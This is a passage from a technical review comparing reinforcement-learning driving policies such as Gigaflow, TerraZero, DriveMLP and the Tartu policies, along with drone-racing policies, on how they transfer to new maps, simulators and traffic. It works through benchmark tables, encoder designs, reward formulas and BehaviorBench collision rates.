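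One policy uses Deep Sets with max pooling, as Gigaflow does, followed by an LSTM. The other is a Transformer in which all objects, including vehicles and road segments, can attend to each other. The team tested both on CARLA and Waymax without further training. The CARLA figures in the table are for the Leaderboard's test routes.

| Policy | Share of route completed | Infraction factor | Driving score | Waymax scenes with a collision |
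|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tartu Deep Sets | 56% | 0.60 | 30 | 4.32% |
| Tartu Transformer | 84% | 0.41 | 29 | 2.20% |
| Gigaflow | 97% | 0.95 | 93 | 0.43% |

The driving score for a route is the share completed multiplied by an infraction factor, which starts at 1 and falls with each violation. The Transformer got much farther than Deep Sets but ran more red lights, so their driving scores were almost equal. On CARLA's two other sets of routes, each Tartu policy beat the other on one, and Gigaflow scored above 90 on both.

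### Why the Tartu policies failed

The team watched recordings of the failures, and many had little to do with how the network encodes traffic. The policies left the planned route in 45% of the CARLA scenarios, for example when stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. They got stuck in 17%. Sometimes, when a policy pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, both braked and neither gave way. In other cases the policy stopped halfway through a tight turn, perhaps because Tartu has few turns like it.

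The team also examined 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the policy had no other vehicle to yield to, and in another 24% it yielded but stopped in the wrong place. The remaining 14% were dangerous. The training reward included no incentive to stop, because Tartu's map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs and the team treated all of these signs as yield signs.

A separate test on the Tartu map suggests that the Transformer ignored these signs. In 63 scenarios, one vehicle approached on a main road and another on a side road with a yield line. The vehicles never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the team removed the yield lines from the input, the outcome changed in only one scenario. Training had not taught the Transformer to use the lines, although its encoder could represent them.

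Most of the Transformer's red-light violations occurred because CARLA and the training simulator defined a violation differently. The team examined 110 violations and estimated that in 84% the vehicle had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation if the vehicle is not yet fully inside the intersection, but the training simulator did not. In the other 16%, the policy ran the red light by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane, which carried no red-light penalty in training because the simulator penalised vehicles only for crossing the line itself.

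Across all three sets of CARLA routes, the Transformer was involved in 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, which is similar to Gigaflow. Its low driving score therefore comes mostly from broken rules and unfinished routes, not crashes.

On Waymax, the team examined 56 failures of its policies:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle appeared in front of or inside the policy's vehicle | 20% |
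| Drove too close to the road edge and hit it | 18% |
| Turned away from the edge too sharply, so the rear hit it | 14% |
| Hit a vehicle that braked ahead or came from the side | 14% |
| Left too little room when passing | 13% |
| Moved into another vehicle's lane and was hit | 11% |
| Other | 10% |

About a third of these failures involved the edge of the road. The braking, passing and lane-invasion cases made up another 38% and fit the team's conclusion that the policies relied too much on other drivers to cooperate. A copy of the policy might have made room in those situations, but an IDM car on a fixed path does not steer out of the way.

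### What could explain the gap

The Tartu Deep Sets policy and Gigaflow encode objects in much the same way, yet their driving scores were 30 and 93. A set encoder is therefore not enough for good transfer. The systems differ in many other respects:

| | Tartu Deep Sets | Tartu Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving experience | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| Training steps | about 200 billion | about 18 billion | about 1 trillion |
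| Network weights | 0.6 million | 0.64 million | 6 million |
| Training roads | Tartu | Tartu | Versions of CARLA maps |
| Route information | Next two waypoints | Next two waypoints | Waypoints, plus distances to the goal from nearby lane points |
| Memory of earlier steps | Yes | No | No |

Familiar roads probably helped Gigaflow in CARLA, but they can't explain its lead on Waymax, where the roads were new to all three policies. Its collision rate there was a tenth of the Tartu Deep Sets policy's and a fifth of the Transformer's. The extra route information could explain why Gigaflow rarely left its route. Network size may matter less than the tenfold difference suggests, since the Tartu team found little benefit from larger networks in preliminary experiments. But those experiments may have been too short to show an advantage that appears only after hundreds of billions of steps.

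The two Tartu policies are more directly comparable, because they share a simulator, a reward and a map. The Transformer had about half as many Waymax collisions as Deep Sets after about an eleventh of the experience. This suggests that a policy with attention learns more from each year of driving. However, the team trained only one policy of each kind, and repeated runs could give different results. The networks also differ in more than attention, since only Deep Sets has a memory and its embeddings are half as long. Gigaflow's low collision rate shows that a policy can do well on Waymax without attention.

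The study gives direct evidence that varied training matters. Each vehicle in the training simulator turned and accelerated up to 10% more or less than the policy commanded, and the policy did not receive the amount as input. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. This failure came from the behaviour of the policy's own vehicle, so no encoder for the surrounding traffic would have prevented it.

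### New cities and left-hand traffic

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) combines Gigaflow's methods with real maps and a wider range of road users. Its simulator, developed at Applied Intuition, takes road layouts from Waymo, nuPlan and CARLA but places the vehicles at random. Copies of the policy drive some of them, and the rest follow rules, including IDM cars with cautious or assertive settings. The simulator also adds parked cars, crash sites, construction zones and pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. The policy uses Deep Sets with max pooling, has about 3.5 million weights, and receives data on up to 20 road users within 50 m.

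To measure transfer between places, the team trained five policies with the same method on different maps: Waymo, all of nuPlan, nuPlan's US cities, Las Vegas alone, and five CARLA towns. It then tested each policy on Waymo and on nuPlan's four cities. Each policy received two scores from 0 to 1, one for how closely simulated traffic resembled real traffic when the policy drove the vehicles, and one for how safely it drove a single vehicle among replayed recordings.

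Training maps made little difference. Average realism ranged from 0.720 for the policy trained on CARLA town maps to 0.731 for the one trained on Waymo maps, and average safety from 0.722 to 0.740. The test location mattered much more. Safety averaged 0.54 in Las Vegas and 0.82 to 0.83 in the other nuPlan cities. Even the policy trained only on Las Vegas maps had no advantage there.

Each policy was tested on only about 100 scenes in each place. If most scenes score either 0 or 1 for safety, chance alone would shift a result of 0.8 by about 0.04, so the test could miss a small loss from unfamiliar roads. The realism scores show one sign of such a loss. On Waymo's scenes, the policy trained on Waymo scored 0.745 and the one trained on nuPlan scored 0.713. In a larger test of policies that also control pedestrians and cyclists, the vehicle realism scores were closer, at 0.740 and 0.733.

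Traffic in Singapore drives on the left, and only the policy trained on all of nuPlan had Singapore in its training data. That policy scored 0.748 for realism there, and the policy trained on US cities scored 0.747. The input may explain much of this, because it includes the direction of each nearby piece of road relative to the vehicle, and the reward penalises driving at an angle to the lane. A policy that follows the direction of its lane will keep to the left in Singapore without having learned which side to drive on.

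Wu and colleagues attribute the successful transfer to their randomisation of vehicles and rewards. That is plausible, but they trained all five policies with the same randomisation and the same encoder. The experiment therefore shows that the complete method transfers well between maps, but not which part of it is responsible.

### Rare situations

A policy can also meet an unfamiliar situation on a familiar road. The InterPlan benchmark changes nuPlan scenes to include construction zones, accidents, jaywalking pedestrians, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. The table compares scores on InterPlan's 80 official scenes with scores on val14, a standard set of ordinary nuPlan scenes. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that simulates several possible paths and picks the best. SPDM is a variant that can consider more paths.

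| Planner | Ordinary scenes (val14) | Rare situations (InterPlan) |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 42 |
| SPDM with 15 paths | 92.3 | 42.0 |
| SPDM with 60 paths | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| TerraZero | 94.2 | 70.9 |

The rule-based planners' results show that a high score in ordinary traffic doesn't guarantee good driving in rare situations. TerraZero's policy scored highest on both benchmarks and scored 71.3 on a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenes. It lost most points there for slow progress along the route, while its score for avoiding at-fault collisions was 95.5 out of 100.

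The tests resembled the policy's training, which limits what these results show about unfamiliar traffic. The policy trained on nuPlan's maps, among simulated crash sites, construction zones and jaywalkers much like those in InterPlan. Its training also included IDM cars, which control the traffic in both benchmarks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and attribute the high score to it. The result is good evidence that generating rare situations in training prepares a policy for them, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle a kind of situation that the designers had not thought of.

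On ordinary nuPlan scenes, Gigaflow's score of 93.8 is arguably the more impressive transfer result, because it is only 0.4 points below TerraZero's and Gigaflow had never trained on nuPlan's maps. TerraZero's team also chose reward weights to suit each benchmark. This required no retraining, but it means the policy was not tested on the two benchmarks with a single fixed driving style.

### Policies trained in a single town

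Policies with less varied training can lose most of their ability on new roads. The three *DriveVLM-RL* policies from the earlier density test trained only in CARLA's Town 2. The table shows the share of test routes they completed there and in four other towns.

| Policy | Town 2 (training) | Town 1 | Town 3 | Town 4 | Town 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
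| VLM-RL | 40% | 3% | 7% | 17% | 0% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 3% | 10% | 7% | 3% |

In the new towns, the average success rate was 14% for ChatScene-PPO, 7% for VLM-RL and 6% for DriveVLM-RL. DriveVLM-RL did best in Town 2 but had the lowest success rate in the new towns, although its collisions there happened at less than half the speed of the others' on average. All three policies had the same network design and input, so the large difference between them in Town 1 must come from their training.

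Part of the decline may come from harder routes. In Town 4, which has large highways, DriveVLM-RL drove an average of 410 m per attempt, compared with 187 m in Town 2, but completed far fewer routes. No policy trained in Town 4 was tested the same way, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from unfamiliar roads.

TerraZero's policy, trained in five CARLA towns, transferred to real street layouts with little apparent loss, but comparing it with the policies trained only in Town 2 doesn't show how much the four extra towns helped. TerraZero also randomised its vehicles and rewards, and its policy received a set of objects, whereas the Town 2 policies received an overhead image of the scene, which a convolutional network processed much like a fine occupancy grid. The simulator drew that image from exact scene data, so neither system had to recognise vehicles in camera footage. *SHRED*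 reports that another system, TerraTransfer, took that further step by linking a self-play policy to a pretrained vision network.

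## Experiments that separate architecture from training

Gigaflow and the Tartu policies differ in too many ways for their benchmark scores to show what the encoder contributed. A fair test of architecture changes only the network and keeps the input, training traffic, reward and learning algorithm the same. Comparing training methods fairly also requires keeping the network the same.

Researchers still have to decide what to hold equal. The two Tartu policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* trained on equal hardware for the same amount of time, which gave Deep Sets eleven times as much driving experience as the Transformer. This is a sensible choice for a team with a fixed budget, but giving both networks the same experience would show which one learns more from each hour of driving. Tuning also complicates the comparison, because training settings that suit one network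 may suit another badly.

Two studies from 2026 come close to a fair test. One concerns cars and the other racing drones.

### One network and four training methods

In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained the same network with four methods and tested it on nuPlan. The network is a form of Deep Sets with mean pooling. It has separate encoders for neighbouring road users, static obstacles, the map, the route and the ego vehicle's motion, and fully connected layers turn their combined output into steering and acceleration.

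The simplest of the four methods, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the recorded driver's next action. It involves no driving during training, so the policy never practises recovering from its own mistakes. The other three methods let the policy drive. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a second network to tell the policy's driving from the recorded driving, and rewards the policy for being hard to tell apart. BC-RL alternates cloning with reinforcement learning on safety-related rewards. The team's own method, expert-guided reinforcement learning, uses PPO and rewards the policy for staying close to the recorded car. With the team's settings, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward at each step is

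$$r = 0.7\,\exp\left(-\frac{\delta}{3\kappa}\right) + 0.3\,\exp\left(-\frac{|\Delta v|}{4}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between the ego vehicle and the recorded car's position at the same moment, $\kappa$ is the distance the recorded car covered since the previous step, and $\Delta v$ is the difference in speed in m/s. Matching the recorded car's position and speed exactly gives a reward of 1. If the recorded car covered 1 m and the ego vehicle is 3 m from it and 2 m/s too slow, the reward is 0.44. If the recorded car covered 2 m, the same errors give a reward of 0.61, because position errors reduce the reward less at higher speeds. An episode ends with a penalty of 1 if the ego vehicle leaves the road, hits something or drives at more than twice the recorded speed.

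This reward makes sense only in log replay, where the other cars cannot react. If the recorded driver waited at a junction for another car to pass, but in simulation that car gave way, waiting would no longer be right to copy. The team therefore trained the policy among replayed vehicles, then tested it both in replayed traffic and among IDM cars, which react. The table gives the nuPlan scores, out of 100, on the val14 scenes.

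| Training method | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.64 | 32.36 |
| AIRL | 51.74 | 58.74 |
| BC-RL | 77.19 | 78.05 |
| Expert-guided RL | 90.38 | 86.51 |

All four policies have the same network, so the 54-point range in IDM traffic must come from their training. Cloning lost 21 points when the traffic began to react, while the expert-guided policy lost four. Following the recorded human path scored 82.02 in IDM traffic, less than the expert-guided policy. The four methods ranked in the same order in IDM traffic on two other sets of nuPlan scenes.

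The comparison is less controlled than it looks. Canevaro and colleagues describe the training data as the same for all methods, but their appendix lists a million scenarios for cloning and about 270,000 longer ones for the methods that drive during training. Cloning had more scenarios, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain its low score. They also report no repeated training runs for these nuPlan scores.

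Much of the 54-point range also reflects the weakness of plain cloning, and the range would be smaller with a stronger form of imitation. Diffusion Planner, an established system that, like cloning, learns from recordings without driving, scores 82.80 in IDM traffic. It plans a whole path instead of a single action, and half of its training examples start from disturbed positions so that it learns to recover.

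The methods were closer together on highway-env, a simpler task. With cloning, 49% of episodes ended early in a collision or off the road, compared with 20% for BC-RL, 9% for AIRL and 7% for expert-guided training. AIRL nearly matched expert-guided training there but was 28 points behind it in nuPlan's IDM traffic.

### One training method and several networks

Canevaro and colleagues then applied expert-guided training to three Transformer-based networks from existing planners. They changed each one to output a single action and gave it data on the ego vehicle's motion. The adapted networks have similar numbers of weights. All scores are for IDM traffic.

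| Network | Weights after adaptation | Original planner | With expert-guided RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 2.0 million | 76.95 | 78.26 |
| PLUTO | 2.4 million | 78.11 | 83.41 |
| Diffusion Planner | 2.3 million | 82.80 | 86.05 |
| Deep Sets | 2.3 million | (none) | 86.51 |

The scores in the last column span eight points, and the simplest network has the highest. Its lead over the adapted Diffusion Planner is only half a point, too small to mean much. Changing the batch size alone lowered the Deep Sets policy's score by two to four points, and having the policy choose an action twice per second during training instead of once lowered the score by four. The team reports these checks only for Deep Sets, so better settings might also have raised the Transformers' scores.

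Network size made little difference. The team trained seven versions of the Deep Sets network, with 112,000 to 8.7 million weights. The score rose from 82.22 for the smallest version to 86.51 at 2.3 million weights, then levelled off. With cloning, every version scored between about 29 and 32.

An appendix includes a smaller Transformer, cut down from Diffusion Planner's encoder to run about as fast as the Deep Sets policy. It has about 500,000 weights, so it is most fairly compared with the 590,000-weight version of Deep Sets. The cloning score for that version is its expert-guided score minus the reported improvement.

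| Network | Cloning | Expert-guided RL |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets, 590,000 weights | 31.76 | 84.96 |
| Transformer, 500,000 weights | 32.44 | 79.68 |

Switching from cloning to expert-guided training raised the score by 53 points for Deep Sets and 47 for the Transformer. The two networks scored within one point of each other with cloning, and Deep Sets scored about five points higher with expert-guided training. However, the two cloned policies may have had different inputs. The cloned Transformer's score in replayed traffic, 61.25, matches the figure listed elsewhere in the appendix for a version without data on the ego vehicle's motion. The version with those data scored 54.76, close to the larger Deep Sets policy's 53.64.

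Those data also show why varying one factor while holding the others at a single setting can mislead. In replayed traffic, adding the ego vehicle's motion to the input raised the expert-guided Deep Sets policy's score from 78.79 to 90.38 but lowered the cloned policy's score from 54.90 to 53.64. A team that tested this input only with cloning would have discarded it. The same could happen with an encoder, so the best design tests every network with every training method.

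### Does training matter more than architecture?

Canevaro and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the gains comes from the training procedure rather than the size and complexity of the model. Their results support this for the networks they compared, but don't show that architecture matters little in general, because its measured effect depends on which architectures a study includes.

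The V-Max experiments of Charraut and colleagues gave almost the opposite result. Starting from one reference policy, they changed only the encoder, the reward or the selection of road data. Success rates ranged from 70% to 97% across encoders, but only from 96% to 97% across three rewards and across four selections of road data. The learning method had a larger effect than the reward or the road data. The best policy trained with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reuses old experience, succeeded in 97.4% of scenes, compared with 90.8% for PPO and 79.4% for cloning. Charraut and colleagues spent most of their tuning effort on soft actor-critic and suspect that this explains part of the difference.

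The two studies may disagree about attention because they compare it with different alternatives. In V-Max, the alternative was a fully connected network for each type of input, which seems to process the eight nearest vehicles as one block. In *DriveMLP*, it was Deep Sets, which, like attention, applies the same weights to every vehicle. If sharing weights is what helps, attention should clearly outperform the fully connected networks but barely outperform Deep Sets, which is what the two studies found.

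The *DriveMLP* study can't test that explanation, because all of its networks are permutation invariant, meaning that the order of the vehicles in the input doesn't affect the output. It shows only that making such a network more complex brought little benefit. It also doesn't test the networks with more vehicles than in training.

No nuPlan training scene is labelled "starting left turn", though scenes with other labels may have included left turns. In val14 scenes of this type with IDM traffic, the Deep Sets policy scored 74.1 and the original Diffusion Planner 72.5, so the simpler network coped about as well.

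The rare situations in InterPlan were much harder. On the 80 official scenes, the Deep Sets policy scored 37.1, compared with 24.7 for Diffusion Planner and 49.3 for PLUTO, which also receives lane centers as input. TerraZero's policy, also a Deep Sets network, scored 70.9 on the same scenes after training with simulated crash sites and construction zones. The two Deep Sets policies differ in pooling, reward and other details, but the 34-point gap is consistent with the training environment having a large effect.

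### Racing drones with more opponents than in training

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) varied both the encoder and the training opponents, and tested policies in races with more drones than in training. They used PPO in simulation to train the policies to fly small four-rotor drones through seven gates on a 75 m circuit, in races of four drones.

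The input describes each opponent with six numbers for its relative position and velocity. The encoder uses attention with four learned queries, much like DecisionPerceiver, so its output doesn't depend on the order of the opponents. An LSTM then combines this output with the drone's own state and the next two gates. In the alternative version, the policy reads a list of ten slots, with zeros in the empty ones, so three opponents fill 18 of the 60 numbers.

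The team compared the policies in 64,000 simulated races of four drones. The list version crashed more than the version with the attention encoder, and it hit gates more often than it hit opponents, whereas all the other policies crashed mainly into opponents. Both versions received the same gate data, which is not part of the opponent list. The list therefore disrupted the drone's basic flying as well as its ability to avoid opponents.

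Training opponents mattered too. Keeping the attention encoder, Geles and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them:

- In independent learning, four policies train together, each with its own network.
- In fictitious self-play, one policy races against earlier versions of itself.
- In league-play, the opponents come from the policy's own past 75% of the time and otherwise from a pool of 20 fixed policies. Four of these fly as fast as possible and ignore other drones, and the other sixteen come from independent learning.

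The team then raced each policy against copies of itself and measured how much of a three-lap race a drone completed before crashing. In four-drone races, drones trained by independent learning completed about 60%, while those trained by self-play or league-play completed about 90%. Policies that had learned together avoided each other almost perfectly because each had settled on its own racing line. Four copies of one policy all tend toward the same line, so they lose this separation. The encoder was the same throughout, so the 30-point difference comes from the training opponents.

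With eight drones, twice the number in training, league-play still did better than self-play, but its completion rate fell to 56%. Some of that decline is unavoidable because each drone faces seven opponents instead of three. As a rough guide, if completion depended only on surviving and each opponent added the same risk, a rate of 90% with three opponents would fall to 78% with seven, still well above the actual result. But crowding also makes each encounter more dangerous, and the team did not train a policy with eight drones for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from unfamiliarity. The crash comparison for the list version used four drones, so it doesn't show whether attention transfers better to eight.

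In real flights with four autonomous drones, the league-play policy completed 91% of the race on average, close to the simulated result. A motion-capture system supplied every drone's position and speed, and all the races were on one track.

The study is useful evidence about road traffic only because policies for drones and cars must both avoid a changing number of moving neighbours, and a badly designed list could cause trouble for either. Its percentages don't apply to cars, because drones have no lanes or rules of priority and race one another through narrow gates at up to 22 m/s. The air from their rotors also disturbs the flight of other drones, far more than cars on a highway disturb one another.

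### Why the padded list is a weak baseline

Geles and colleagues attribute the list version's poor results to missing or arbitrarily ordered observations. Order alone seems unlikely to explain the results, because three opponents have only six possible orderings and the policies trained for about 200 million steps. Even if the opponents could occupy any of the ten slots, there would be only 720 arrangements.

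The zeros may be more harmful. Positions and velocities are relative to the drone, so six zeros describe an opponent at the drone's own position and velocity. The description of the input includes no presence flag to distinguish this from an empty slot. Slots that are always empty do little damage, since the network can learn to ignore them. But the team also hid opponents at random during training, so a slot could switch from showing a distant drone to showing an apparent collision in a single step. A presence flag would remove the ambiguity, as would filling empty slots with imaginary distant drones, as Huegle and colleagues did with cars.

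A list sorted by distance would be a stronger baseline than one in arbitrary order. In Duan and colleagues' experiment with artificial functions, the benefit of sorting sometimes depended heavily on the number of vehicles. On the sixth function, sorting made no difference with five vehicles (an error of about 65 unsorted and 66 sorted), but with 20 vehicles it cut the error from 833 to 508. Tests in small scenes can therefore miss how poorly an arbitrary list performs in large ones.

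That experiment is also a good example of how to match networks. All three had the same number of layers and units, and they would have been identical with only one vehicle in the scene. The summed encoding still gets more training examples from the same data, because a million scenes with 20 vehicles give its shared weights 20 million examples of a vehicle. This advantage comes from sharing weights rather than from order invariance, which a sorted list also has.

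Duan, Ren and colleagues (2021) later used the summed encoding in reinforcement learning on a simulated four-lane highway (*Encoding Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Autonomous Driving in Multi-lane Scenarios*). They report final performance about three times that of the same algorithm without the encoding. This ratio is hard to interpret, because adding a constant to the reward at every step would change the ratio without changing how well either policy drives.

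### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare four networks on the same driving task. One would read the vehicles as a list sorted by distance, one would read them as a list in random order, one would use Deep Sets, and one would use an attention encoder. All four would receive the same information about the same vehicles and have similar numbers of weights, the same amount of driving experience and equal tuning budgets. The lists would have enough slots for the densest test traffic, with flags marking which slots hold a vehicle.

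As in the lane-change experiment of Huegle and colleagues, each network would train twice, once with at most six vehicles in range and once with the full variety of traffic densities. Both versions would then drive at the same densities, including some with ten or fourteen vehicles in range. The encoder whose performance drops least with the restricted training transfers best. The scores should include collisions, and the tests should run without a safety module, which could hide unsafe decisions.

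The four networks would also help separate the possible explanations. If the main problem is having to learn that order is irrelevant, the random list should do worst and the sorted list should do about as well as Deep Sets. If sharing weights across vehicles matters most, Deep Sets and attention should both beat the sorted list. If the main problem is how an encoder combines vehicles, Deep Sets should do well up to six vehicles and then decline, and versions with sum, mean and max pooling should decline differently.

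Shuffling the list of vehicles during testing would measure how sensitive each policy still is to their order. Hart and Knoll's noise test only approximated this, because the noise could also change which vehicles were in the list. Their ordinary network also had roughly twice as many weights as their graph network, based on the stated layer widths.

No published study appears to have run the whole experiment. Several have run parts of it:

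| Study | Task | Networks | More vehicles than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Artificial functions | Sorted list, arbitrary list, Deep Sets | No |
| Huegle and colleagues | Lane changes | List by lane, grid, Deep Sets, Set2Set | Yes |
| Contreras and colleagues | Highway, intersection, roundabout | Deep Sets, attention | No |
| Charraut and colleagues | Recorded city traffic | Fully connected, attention | No |
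| Canevaro and colleagues | Recorded city traffic | Deep Sets, Transformers | No |
| Geles and colleagues | Drone racing | Padded list, attention | Yes, for attention |

The lane-change experiment comes closest for driving, but it lacks a list in random order and an attention encoder without an LSTM.

The amount of computation would be manageable. Four networks, two kinds of training and ten repetitions make 80 training runs. A *DriveMLP* run on nuPlan takes about 30 hours on a machine with four graphics chips, so all 80 would take about 100 days on one machine, plus time for tuning. Training in a simpler simulator such as highway-env would take far less time, since the expert-guided policies there trained for only about 100,000 steps instead of 100 million.

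## Tests with drivers who behave differently from those in training

A set encoder can represent the positions and speeds of other cars, but the policy also has to anticipate what their drivers will do next, which it learns from the drivers in training. If those drivers always brake when another car cuts in, the policy may learn to cut in, and then cut in front of a driver who doesn't brake.

### How an IDM driver reacts

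The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a car's acceleration to

$$a\,\Bigl(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\Bigr)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead, $s^*$ the desired gap and $a$ the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ sets how quickly acceleration decreases as the car approaches its desired speed.

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s with a desired speed of 30 m/s, and its gap is 30 m with a desired gap of 32 m. If δ is 4, the speed term is $(20/30)^4$, or 0.20, and the gap term is $(32/30)^2$, or 1.14, so the bracket is −0.34. With a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s², the car brakes at about 0.5 m/s² because it is slightly too close to the car ahead, even though it is below its desired speed.

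The desired gap grows with the car's speed and with the speed $\Delta v$ at which it is closing on the car ahead:

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

A minimum gap $s_0$ of 2 m and a time headway $T$ of 1.5 s give the 32 m in the example if both cars are driving at 20 m/s. The last term, in which $b$ is a comfortable rate of braking, makes the car react strongly when a slower car pulls in ahead of it. For example, suppose the ego vehicle, driving at 9 m/s, pulls in 15 m ahead of an IDM car driving at 12 m/s. With the settings that Distelzweig and colleagues use, the IDM car immediately brakes at about 3.2 m/s². A distracted driver who didn't brake would hit the ego vehicle after five seconds.

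A policy that trains among IDM cars can cut in like this thousands of times without a collision, so the learning algorithm gives the manoeuvre a high value, which is correct for IDM traffic.

Self-play can produce similar habits. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, argue that policies with a shared objective learn to cooperate, after which their training scenes become uneventful and repetitive. Copies of a policy may also settle on conventions that people don't follow, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. For example, two cars that meet on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep right or if both keep left. A reward for reaching the destination safely favours neither convention, so the copies could learn to keep left in a country where people keep right.

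### BehaviorBench

In May 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues published BehaviorBench, which tests the same planner (the policy or program that controls the ego vehicle) in eight kinds of traffic.

| Traffic | What controls the surrounding vehicles |
|---|---|
| IDM | The rule above, with a desired speed of 15 m/s |
| Self-play | A PPO policy that trained among copies of itself |
| SMART | A network that learned to imitate recorded drivers and chooses movements half a second at a time |
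| Replay | Recorded human movements, which do not react |
| Aggressive | A policy with a 45 m/s speed limit and a low collision penalty |
| Normal | The same policy with a 20 m/s limit and a collision penalty ten times as high |
| Cautious | The same policy with a 10 m/s limit, the high collision penalty and a penalty for being within eight seconds of hitting the car ahead |
| Mixed | A mixture of the aggressive, normal and cautious styles |

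The last four use reward conditioning, so a single network produces all three styles. The aggressive cars overtake and tailgate. In one scene, a cautious car waiting at an intersection reversed to make room for an aggressive one.

The benchmark has two sets of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's validation data. One is a random sample, and the other contains the scenes that the team scored highest for interaction between vehicles. The number of vehicles whose recorded paths cross the ego vehicle's path counts for 30% of the score, the largest share. The rest depends on near-collisions, sudden changes in speed or steering close to other vehicles, the number of vehicles nearby and the distance to the goal. The team halved a scene's score if the ego vehicle could reach its goal without turning or changing lanes.

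A planner's score for one scene is

$$G\,(1-C)\,(1-O)\,(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{alignment}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{center}})$$

$G$ is 1 if the ego vehicle reaches its goal, $C$ is 1 if it causes a collision, and $O$ is 1 if it leaves the road. Otherwise each is 0. The three terms in the last bracket measure comfort, alignment with the lane and closeness to the lane center, each from 0 to 1. A vehicle that reaches its goal safely with values of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 for these terms scores 0.59, but causing a collision reduces its score to zero.

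The next table gives average scores on the interactive scenes, multiplied by 100. PDM is the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, and the hybrid combines it with the self-play policy. Scores for the self-play policy and the hybrid are averages over three training runs.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 20.61 | 15.11 | 15.74 | 12.17 |
| PDM | 29.23 | 24.11 | 30.44 | 20.68 |
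| SMART | 33.84 | 28.13 | 36.76 | 38.29 |
| Self-play policy | 59.45 | 45.08 | 47.23 | 37.07 |
| Hybrid | 73.98 | 57.10 | 62.90 | 52.37 |

The self-play policy scored 59.45 among copies of itself, 45.08 among IDM drivers and 37.07 among replayed human drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it overfits to the drivers it trained with. But PDM, which had not trained with any of these drivers, also scored 18% lower in IDM traffic and 29% lower in replay than among the self-play cars, compared with drops of 24% and 38% for the self-play policy. Much of the drop therefore comes from the traffic itself, probably because cars trained by self-play are good at making room for any driver.

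### How often the planners caused collisions

Collision rates give clearer evidence of overfitting. The table shows the share of interactive scenes in which each planner caused a collision. For the self-play policy and the hybrid, the figures appear to come from only one of the three training runs.

| Traffic | Self-play policy | PDM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
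| IDM | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Aggressive | 3.6% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| Normal | 5.0% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| Cautious | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Mixed | 5.0% | 5.8% | 2.6% |
| Replay | 21.2% | 3.1% | 11.5% |

The self-play policy caused about eight times as many collisions among IDM drivers as among copies of itself, and about nine times as many in SMART traffic. PDM's collision rate hardly changed in SMART traffic. It rose from 0.9% to 1.7% in IDM traffic, but with 1,000 scenes that difference could be chance. These two comparisons are good evidence that the self-play policy depends on familiar drivers. The results with cautious drivers are less clear, because PDM's rate also rose sharply. PDM assumes that other cars will keep their current speed, so it may collide more among drivers who often slow down.

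The rates are more useful for comparing one planner across different traffic than for ranking the planners, because a car that makes little progress has fewer chances to hit something. PDM, which can't change lanes, reached its goal in only 25% of interactive scenes with IDM traffic, compared with 80% for the self-play policy.

The self-play policy's collision rate was highest in replay, at 21.2%, but unfamiliar human habits probably explain only part of that. When it drove among SMART's cars, which imitate human drivers but can also react to the ego vehicle, it caused collisions in 4.6% of scenes, only slightly more than in IDM traffic. Most of the difference between 4.6% and 21.2% therefore probably arises because replayed cars cannot brake or move aside.

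### More self-play did not help

Distelzweig and colleagues also tested whether longer training would close the gap. They trained policies by self-play for 100 billion agent steps. Each agent step is a tenth of a second of driving by one vehicle, so the total is about 320 years of driving. At intervals during training, they measured how often each policy caused collisions in the interactive scenes.

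One policy was trained with a simple reward that covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its collision rate among copies of itself was close to zero at every checkpoint. In IDM traffic, the rate was an order of magnitude higher and did not steadily improve. The gap between self-play and IDM traffic was larger for a second policy, which had a more complex reward that included comfort and lane alignment. The complex reward describes good driving in more detail, but every car in training still pursues the same objective, so the policy doesn't encounter drivers with other priorities.

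BehaviorBench's curves are good evidence against relying on more of the same training, at least up to 100 billion steps. Gigaflow's training was about ten times as long, and some of its merging skills appeared only between 10 and 100 billion steps. A late improvement is therefore possible, although the curves show no sign of one.

### Why order invariance does not help

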